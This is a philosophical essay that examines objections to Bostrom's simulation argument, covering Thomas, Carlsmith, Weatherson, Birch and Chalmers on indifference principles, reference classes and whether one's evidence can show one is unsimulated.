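To find the odds that I am a simulant, compare three situations:

- There are no simulants, and I am not one. Give this a weight of 9.
- There are 100 simulants for every non-simulant, and I am not a simulant. This is a ninth as likely, so its weight is 1.
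- There are 100 simulants for every non-simulant, and I am a simulant. By calibration this is 100 times as likely as the previous situation, so its weight is 100.

The weights for not being a simulant add up to 10, against 100 for being one, so the odds are 10 to 1 that I am a simulant. This is a minimum, because I could also be a simulant in some situation not on the list, such as a world where everybody in the reference class is simulated. The same steps work for any set of possible ratios:

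Odds(I am a simulant) ≥ expected ratio, given that I am not a simulant

Someone who believes that simulants can learn nothing about the ground level can accept every step of the argument. The argument also does not begin from evidence that simulants exist. In the example, if I am not a simulant, there are probably no simulants.

The argument is weakest in its choice of reference class, because making admissibility more secure tends to make high expectation less so, and vice versa. If I define the class so narrowly that it includes everything I know about myself, admissibility holds trivially, since I have no further evidence. But if I am not a simulant, probably few or no simulants match me in every detail, so the expected ratio falls. If I define the class broadly, it may contain huge numbers of simulants, but then something else I know may bear on whether I am one. Thomas's example is that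 the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Most simulated worlds probably aren't, as it would be easier to simulate a small inhabited region and make the rest look real. Including this fact in the definition reduces the number of simulants in the class, while leaving it out means ignoring evidence that I am not one. One possible reply is that I know only that the universe appears vast and lifeless, as it would to many simulants too. Thomas also points out that if the expected ratio is enormous, admissibility can fail quite badly and the odds that I am a simulant will still be high.

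Thomas nevertheless sides with Crawford on what I should conclude if I found a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulations. Bostrom holds that this discovery should make me confident that I am a simulant. Thomas replies that it raises the odds only if simulants are more likely than non-simulants to make it. They may well be less likely, since most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations of their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 10 to 1 that I am a simulant, and that one unsimulated person in ten would find such a laboratory but only one simulant in a hundred would. The discovery then multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.1, reducing them to even. The laboratory makes the expected ratio high, but my evidence now includes a relevant fact that the old reference class leaves out, so admissibility fails. If I switch to the class of people who have found such laboratories,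 the expected ratio within it need not be any higher than before.

So Crawford can be right about the laboratory without refuting the simulation argument. On Thomas's account, the argument depends on what an unsimulated civilisation like ours might do, and I can estimate that without finding any simulants.

### Carlsmith's objection to Thomas

Carlsmith thinks Thomas's argument proves too much. He imagines a world where running simulations appears prohibitively expensive, everybody regards it as an abomination, the government has sworn never to do it, and an asteroid will very likely kill everyone soon. Excellent forecasters, who take for granted that they are not simulated, still see a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion simulations of the present. The expected ratio is about a billion, so by Thomas's argument the people in this world should be almost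 certain that they are simulants.

Carlsmith shows where he would resist with an example. Suppose I start out 99 per cent confident that I am unsimulated and there are no simulants, and 1 per cent confident that I am unsimulated and there are a billion simulants for each person like me. Calibration and admissibility together rule this out, because they require me to think it a billion times more probable that I am a simulant in the crowded world than that I am unsimulated in it. Thomas keeps the 99-to-1 ratio between these two hypotheses fixed, which pushes my credence that I am unsimulated below one in ten million. But Carlsmith says that this ratio dates from before I had considered simulation arguments. I could instead keep the 99 per cent and move nearly all of the 1 per cent to being a simulant, which would give me a credence of about 0.01 that I am simulated.

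This has its own problem. If I suppose that I am not simulated, my credence that there are a billion simulants per person drops from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred billion, although I have learned nothing new about computers or what our descendants will want. Carlsmith admits that a high expected ratio seems very reasonable if I am not a simulant. It also seems reasonable to keep some credence in not being one, and he concludes that "something has to give".

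### An argument from priors

Carlsmith divides simulation arguments into two types. Type 1 arguments, which he thinks include Bostrom's, rest on the premise that certain empirical claims about computing power are very likely true. Type 2 arguments don't rely on such claims. Their only claim is that I can give at most very little credence to being an unsimulated person in a world where almost everyone in a suitable class that includes me is a simulant.

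He defends this with another imagined broadcast. A trusted government announces that humanity is alone in the universe and will run exactly a billion simulations of its own past. The simulations will be imperfect, and no simulant will have the same books on their shelves as you do. The simulants will hear similar broadcasts, but the government will switch them off before they can run any simulations of their own. If you believe all of this, your bookshelf proves that you are not a simulant.

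Carlsmith's answer depends on what you should have thought likely before you saw any books. In a world with one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones, all with broadcasts of this kind, your particular books are no more likely to turn up on the unsimulated planet than on any given simulated one. So whatever credence you give to the government's story, you must give about as much to each of a billion similar stories in which the same books are simulated. He suspects that this holds even if the government promises to simulate only squid people with tentacles, because humans who simulate squid are no more likely, in advance, than some other animal that simulates humans and misleads them into expecting to simulate squid. Many people think this goes too far, and Carlsmith is not certain of it.

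I can accept that I am not one of the simulants in the broadcast and still make this argument, so Crawford's point about finding simulations doesn't refute it. The charge of instability doesn't refute it either, because the argument doesn't rely on my evidence about computers holding in the simulators' world. To reject the argument, Crawford would have to say that I may assume in advance that experiences like mine belong to the unsimulated few, which is much harder to defend than the point about finding simulations.

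But a Type 2 argument only rules out a combination of beliefs. Suppose I began with a credence of 0.2 that most people like me are simulants, while feeling sure that I was not one. Carlsmith lists several ways to repair this, including raising my credence that I am a simulant to 0.2, or cutting my credence that most people like me are simulants to almost nothing and still believing that I am unsimulated. He says the второй option "smacks of" dogmatism, but he doesn't claim to know where my credences should end up. To argue for the simulation hypothesis, I would still need a reason to take a high ratio seriously, and Crawford's doubts about evidence from the wrong world apply to it.

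The argument from priors may also revive the first objection. Carlsmith says in a note, citing Crawford, that parts of the reasoning about simulants and about freak observers are probably either both sound or both unsound. If a billion freak observers share the experiences of one ordinary person, I cannot be confident that I am the ordinary one, for the same reason that I cannot trust my bookshelf. The natural response is to doubt the cosmology, but Carlsmith finds the equivalent response to simulants dogmatic. Page's point about ordered experience would justify the response to freak observers, but the response to simulants needs a different justification.

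## Weatherson and Birch on what evidence we have

Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, assumes that simulated characters could become conscious. He thinks humanity is unlikely to die out before running such simulations, hit a limit on computing power or lose interest in them, so he expects simulants to outnumber unsimulated humans by a wide margin. He rejects only the last step of Bostrom's argument, from that expectation to the belief that I am probably a simulant.

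### Four readings of the indifference principle

The bland indifference principle concerns a single property, being a simulant. Weatherson thinks it owes its appeal to a general rule about any property Φ:

Cr(Φ | f_Φ = x) = x

Bostrom's argument relies on the rule that if a fraction x of humanlike observers have a property Φ, my credence that I have Φ should be x. Weatherson considers four ways to read this rule and finds that none of them supports the argument.

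Suppose first that the rule covers my present credences about every property. Then it is plainly false, as Bostrom agrees. If I know that I enjoy spaghetti westerns, I shouldn't doubt it even if few humanlike observers enjoy them.

A natural repair is to apply the rule only when I don't know whether I have the property in question. Weatherson's counterexample uses a made-up property, being a "suman". Suppose that last night I stubbed my toe while drinking vodka in a rocking chair, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument. Call this experience C. I am almost certainly the only observer who has had it. Weatherson defines a suman as either an unsimulated human who has had C or a simulant who has not.

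In a group of 100 observers, 90 of them simulants, about 90 are sumans, because hardly anyone has had C. I don't know whether I am a simulant, so I don't know whether I am a suman, and by the rule my credence in each should be about 0.9. But I know that I have had C, and the only sumans who have had C are unsimulated humans. Following the rule, I should therefore be about 90 per cent confident that I am a simulant and about 90 per cent confident that I am not.

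Being a suman looks like a cheat, because I know something relevant to whether I am one. Weatherson's third reading is meant to exclude such properties by ruling out any that I know I could have only in some more specific way. If I am a suman, I must be an unsimulated one who has had C, so this reading excludes being a suman. But it also excludes being a simulant, because if I am a simulant, I must be one who has had C. No purely formal restriction will help, since we can define "human" in terms of "suman" just as easily as the other way round.

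On the fourth reading, the rule governs only the credences I should have before I take my evidence into account. To reach a conclusion about what I should believe now, Bostrom needs two premises:

- P1. Before I consider my evidence, my credence that I am a simulant, given that a fraction x of humanlike observers are simulants, should be x.
- P2. All my evidence is probabilistically independent of whether I am a simulant.

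Weatherson finds P1 reasonable but sees no good reason to accept P2. He suspects that people accept it through a simple fallacy. Having no reason to think that C is more or less likely for a human than for a simulant doesn't give me a reason to think it *equally* likely, which is what P2 requires. The fallacious reasoning would also show that C is equally likely for sumans and non-sumans, which contradicts its being equally likely for humans and simulants. Checking my experiences one at a time isn't enough either, since they may be evidence only in combination. If I toss two fair coins, seeing one result gives me no evidence about whether they match, but seeing both shows me whether they do.

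One might reply that "human" is a natural category and "suman" a contrived one. Weatherson answers that evidence should affect natural hypotheses more. Looking at emeralds makes us confident that they are green, and gives us little reason to believe contrived alternatives. This shows that P2 needs an argument, but not that a stubbed toe, or anything else in my experience, favours my being unsimulated. Weatherson therefore concludes only that it is permissible, though perhaps not mandatory, for me to be very confident that I am human even while knowing that most humanlike beings are simulants.

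Chalmers avoids the suman problem in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* by starting with observers whose experiences exactly match one's own. All of them have had C, so the sumans among them are the unsimulated ones, and the contradiction disappears. But in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a blog post about the debate, Weatherson (2004) doubts that anybody else has experiences exactly like his. If he is the only member of the class, he learns nothing by counting other simulants.

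Chalmers thinks the other simulants are still relevant, because the expected fraction of simulants must be the same among my exact matches as among humanlike beings generally. If these fractions differed, something in my experience would be a sign that I am, or am not, a simulant, and his definition of "humanlike" already includes all such signs. This is P2 in another form, so Weatherson can ask for an argument here too. The best available argument is probably Carlsmith's point that, before I looked at my bookshelf, I had no reason to expect my particular books in the unsimulated world rather than in a simulated one.

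### Seeing a table

Weatherson gives another reason to doubt P2, based on externalism about evidence, the view that evidence can include things outside the mind. On this view, when I see a table, the table is part of my evidence, and somebody who hallucinates a table lacks that evidence even if everything seems the same to them. If simulants only seem to see tables, my evidence is not independent of whether I am a simulant, because no simulant could have it. Weatherson adds a version based on W. V. O. Quine's view that our evidence consists of stimulations of our sense organs. A simulant could not have this evidence either, because it has no eyes for light to stimulate.

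The obvious objection is that a simulant would feel just as sure of seeing a table. In his blog post, Weatherson replies that "I couldn't tell if I were a simulant" doesn't imply "I can't tell now", because a person in a bad situation may lack abilities that a person in a good one has. For example, someone who has drunk four martinis may be unable to tell that they are less steady than they were after two. After two, they may still have been able to tell that they were fit to walk down the steps.

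All this assumes that Weatherson is not a simulant, which a commenter on the post found odd. Weatherson says he wants to know whether Bostrom's argument can compel him to give up a belief he already holds, not to convince a sceptic. He may therefore use that belief until the argument gives him a reason to drop it. This seems fair, since Bostrom says in his FAQ that the simulation argument begins by supposing that things are as we believe they are.

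Weatherson later criticised Elga's indifference principle for exact duplicates as well. Besides the complaint about risk and uncertainty, he objects that the principle assumes an internalist view of evidence. He also shows that it fails for someone with infinitely many duplicates, who would have to give each possible identity a probability of zero even though the probabilities should add up to one.

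Bostrom replied to the 2003 paper in 2005. Birch reports that Bostrom agrees in this reply that the bland principle is reasonable only as a constraint on credences before one takes further evidence into account. That amounts to accepting the fourth reading, which leaves P2 in dispute. On P2, Bostrom answers that appearances cannot be trusted where illusions are ubiquitous.

Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, supports the same answer with examples. Suppose a reliable authority tells me that half the world's people, chosen at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-looking environment. I seem to see a cat. Chalmers thinks I should be only 50 per cent confident that a real cat is in front of me, even if one is. Or suppose that nine out of ten zoo "zebras" are holograms. Even if I am looking at a real zebra, I should be 90 per cent confident that it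 is a hologram. He then supposes that every zoo zebra is a hologram in nine countries out of ten, and finally that every apparent table is a simulation in nine worlds out of ten. In that last case, I should be 90 per cent confident that my table is a simulation.

Most externalists can accept these verdicts, because they allow other evidence to defeat the evidence of the senses. Chalmers knows of one externalist, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that I might still *know* I am seeing a zebra after hearing about the holograms, but even she says it would be unreasonable to believe it.

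The examples are convincing, and they seriously weaken the externalist reply. Seeing a table does little to reassure me if I have accepted that most people who seem to see one are simulants. But in each example, I get the statistic from a source that stays trustworthy even if I am one of the people deceived. The authority who tells me about the drug, for instance, is not part of the hallucination. My only evidence for the statistic about simulants, however, comes from the world whose reality is in doubt.

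### Birch's three assumptions

Weatherson noticed this problem and set it aside in a parenthesis. If we are simulants, he says, the true ratio of simulants to humans is probably even higher than the one we calculated. Birch thinks the problem is much worse than that. He identifies two assumptions in Bostrom's argument:

- *Good Evidence*: scientific evidence supports claims about the fundamental physical limits of computation.
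- *Impoverished Evidence*: my evidence does not support any claim that bears on whether I am a simulant, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to show that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations. He needs Impoverished Evidence because the indifference principle applies only to people who can't tell which group they are in, like the carriers of junk DNA. Birch adds an assumption of his own:

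- *Parity of Evidence*: my access to facts about my own body is at least as good as my access to facts about the limits of computation.

The three claims cannot all be true. If my evidence about the limits of computation is good, and my evidence about my body is at least as good, then I have good evidence that I have real hands, which contradicts Impoverished Evidence. Bostrom must trust physicists about the ultimate powers of computers yet doubt that he has hands, a combination Birch calls "selective scepticism".

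The simplest solution is to give up Impoverished Evidence, but Bostrom would then lose the indifference principle and could not conclude anything about whether I am a simulant.

### A disjunction with four parts

If Bostrom gives up Good Evidence instead, he can still use his reply to the charge of instability. He argues that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is accurate and the original reasoning applies. He concludes that one of his three alternatives must be true either way.

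The first half of this reply works only if the third alternative says that *we* are simulants, rather than that almost all observers are. As Birch points out, our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate me, and then there might be very few simulants. Bostrom is therefore entitled only to the weaker claim that either I am a simulant, or almost no civilisations become posthuman, or almost none of those that do are interested in running simulations, or almost all observers are simulants.

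Birch has two complaints about this version before he gets to the probabilities. First, Bostrom would have to explain why the list includes simulations but leaves out brains in vats and deceiving demons. Second, Bostrom's argument would lose its novelty, which was to draw a sceptical worry from empirical research instead of assuming one at the start.

The probabilities cause more trouble. If my credence is 0.7 that civilisations die out or lose interest, the original version left at least 0.3 for the claim that almost everybody is a simulant. The four-part version leaves 0.3 for something weaker: *if I am not a simulant*, almost everybody else is. To get from there to a credence about myself, Bostrom needs a new principle, which Birch calls BIP*:

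Cr(SIM | if not SIM, then f_sim = x) ≥ x

Birch tests it with a modified DNA case. I hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence S, but I also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch doesn't think my credence that I carry S should then be at least 0.6. If I have no reason to think I don't carry S, I have no reason to believe the figure. If I do have such a reason, it is evidence about me in particular, so I shouldn't rely on indifference.

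That sounds right, but BIP* follows from the ordinary indifference principle, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion that Birch joined. The conditional "if I am not a simulant, the fraction is x" is true in exactly two situations:

- A: the fraction is x.
- B: the fraction is something else, and I am a simulant.

In A, the ordinary principle gives me a credence of x that I am a simulant. In B, I certainly am one. If p is the probability of A given that one of the two holds, then

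P(SIM | A or B) = xp + (1 − p)

which is never less than x. With x = 0.99 and p = 0.5, it comes to 0.495 + 0.5 = 0.995. Learning the conditional rules out only situations in which I am *not* a simulant, so it cannot make my being one less likely. The same goes for the DNA case, where x = 0.6 and p = 0.5 would give 0.8.

Birch accepted that the calculation was valid and that his article had stated BIP* wrongly, but answered that "A or B" leaves out part of my evidence. In A, the fraction is what it appears to be, so my evidence about it is accurate. Accurate evidence is much more likely if I am not a simulant, so my credence that I am a simulant, given A, may be lower than x.

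Some invented figures show how much this helps him. Let 99 out of 100 observers be simulants, and suppose that every unsimulated person has accurate evidence about the fraction but only one simulant in a hundred does. For each unsimulated person with accurate evidence there is then about one such simulant, so my credence in A falls from 0.99 to about 0.5. If p is still 0.5, my overall credence is

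0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75

Birch is right that this is below 0.99, but it is still far too high to ignore. Even if I gave B zero probability, my credence would be about 0.5. For my credence to be small, accurate evidence would have to be much rarer among simulants than one in a hundred, and I would also need to think B very unlikely.

The reader replied that restating BIP* could not save the article, because the original BIP* and the four-part disjunction already give Bostrom his result. Birch would have to deny the ordinary indifference principle, given everything we now know. This seems correct, and it brings Birch closer to Weatherson than his three assumptions suggest. If accurate evidence about computers is more common among unsimulated people, my evidence is not independent of whether I am a simulant, and P2 is false.

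In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers offers a dilemma much like Bostrom's. He argues that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, because that is the most likely explanation for such misleading evidence. If the evidence is not badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation by the original argument. The first half is open to question because physicists could be badly wrong about computers for ordinary reasons. The second is open to Birch's answer that supposing our evidence is accurate makes it less likely that we are simulants. Chalmers concedes that simulations may take too much computing power, and that the simulation argument can easily become an argument for doubting some scientific knowledge.

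Godfrey-Smith (2025) raises a broader worry of the same kind in *Simulation Scenarios*. He holds that anyone who seriously suspects they are in a simulation must also suspect that their memories and background knowledge are worthless. Chalmers replies that if simulated objects are real, I can suspect that I am in a simulation without doubting my memories or background knowledge. Godfrey-Smith agrees that I can, but asks what reason I would have to trust memories that, on my own view, hidden agents control.

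### Can selective scepticism be reasonable?

Bostrom's remaining option is to reject Parity of Evidence and explain why someone might know more about the limits of computers than about their own hands. Birch considers several explanations.

One argument is that the limits of computation are the same whatever a computer is made of, so someone in a simulation could study them as well as someone outside one. Birch replies that the limits depend on the material and on the laws of physics. Bostrom himself says that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than his estimates assume.

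Birch concludes that a simulant could be confident only that the real limits on computing power allow at least one ancestor-simulation. Weatherson's parenthesis seems to rely on something like the idea that simulants can work out a lower bound on those limits from the computers in their own world. A computer that runs a simulated computer must be at least as powerful as the one it simulates, so if my world contains machines that could simulate billions of people, the machine running my world must be able to do the same. But the simulators could make me believe in such machines without building them, by giving me the right experiences, such as reading articles about what a planet-sized computer could do.

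The last explanation uses exact duplicates. Elga argues that Dr. Evil can doubt which of two people he is without doubting what the world is like. Birch agrees that this could work if both people have the same evidence and the original's evidence is accurate, because the duplicate's beliefs about the world are then accurate too. But this fails if there is any known difference between the two. For example, if I might be a brain in a vat whose experiences match a real person's except for the colour of bananas, I can no longer trust my beliefs about the colour of bananas.

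It would be enough for Bostrom's purposes if simulated and unsimulated people had equally accurate evidence about computers, even if no simulant matched anybody exactly. Birch sees no reason to believe that they do, because posthuman civilisations might mislead their simulants about physics as much as they liked. He may be too quick here, since Bostrom concentrates on ancestor-simulations, and simulators who want to recreate their own past have some reason to copy their own physics, or at least what their ancestors believed about it. But this helps only if most simulations are ancestor-simulations, and my evidence that they are may itself be misleading if I am simulated.

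### Crawford's objections and the nature of evidence

Weatherson disputes the indifference principle, while Birch disputes whether the premises of Bostrom's argument are compatible. Weatherson's view is closer than Birch's to Crawford's second objection, that evidence for simulants is no reason to think I am one. He makes nearly the same point in the comments under his blog post, where he says that since we are not in the same kind of epistemic situation as simulants, making more of them doesn't particularly change ours. Birch supports the charge of epistemic instability that Thomas attributes to Crawford, and the related doubt about evidence from the wrong world.

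Birch's point applies to freak observers too, though he doesn't discuss them. Someone who concludes from cosmology that they are a Boltzmann brain is also selectively sceptical, because they trust their evidence about the distant future of the universe but doubt that they have a body. Crawford can welcome the comparison, since he claims in his first objection only that the two arguments succeed or fail together.

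If evidence is purely a matter of how things seem, a simulant or a freak observer with my experiences has all my evidence, and externalism no longer supports Crawford's second objection. I can still say that I am not one of the simulants I have found. Birch's doubts about computing power also remain, since he grants this view of evidence for the sake of argument when he discusses duplicates. So does Weatherson's complaint that nobody has argued for P2. But none of these gives me positive evidence that I am unsimulated. Crawford's first objection is unaffected, because it concerns freak observers whose experiences are just like mine.

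If evidence does include the table in front of me, defenders of the simulation argument might answer that first objection by saying that my evidence rules out my being a freak observer but not my being a simulant. Chalmers thinks that tables in a simulation are real, so a simulant can see one, whereas a Boltzmann brain alone in empty space sees nothing. But his own zebra example makes it hard for him to use this answer. If most observers who seem to see a table are Boltzmann brains, then by the reasoning he applies to holograms, I should be confident that there is no table there.
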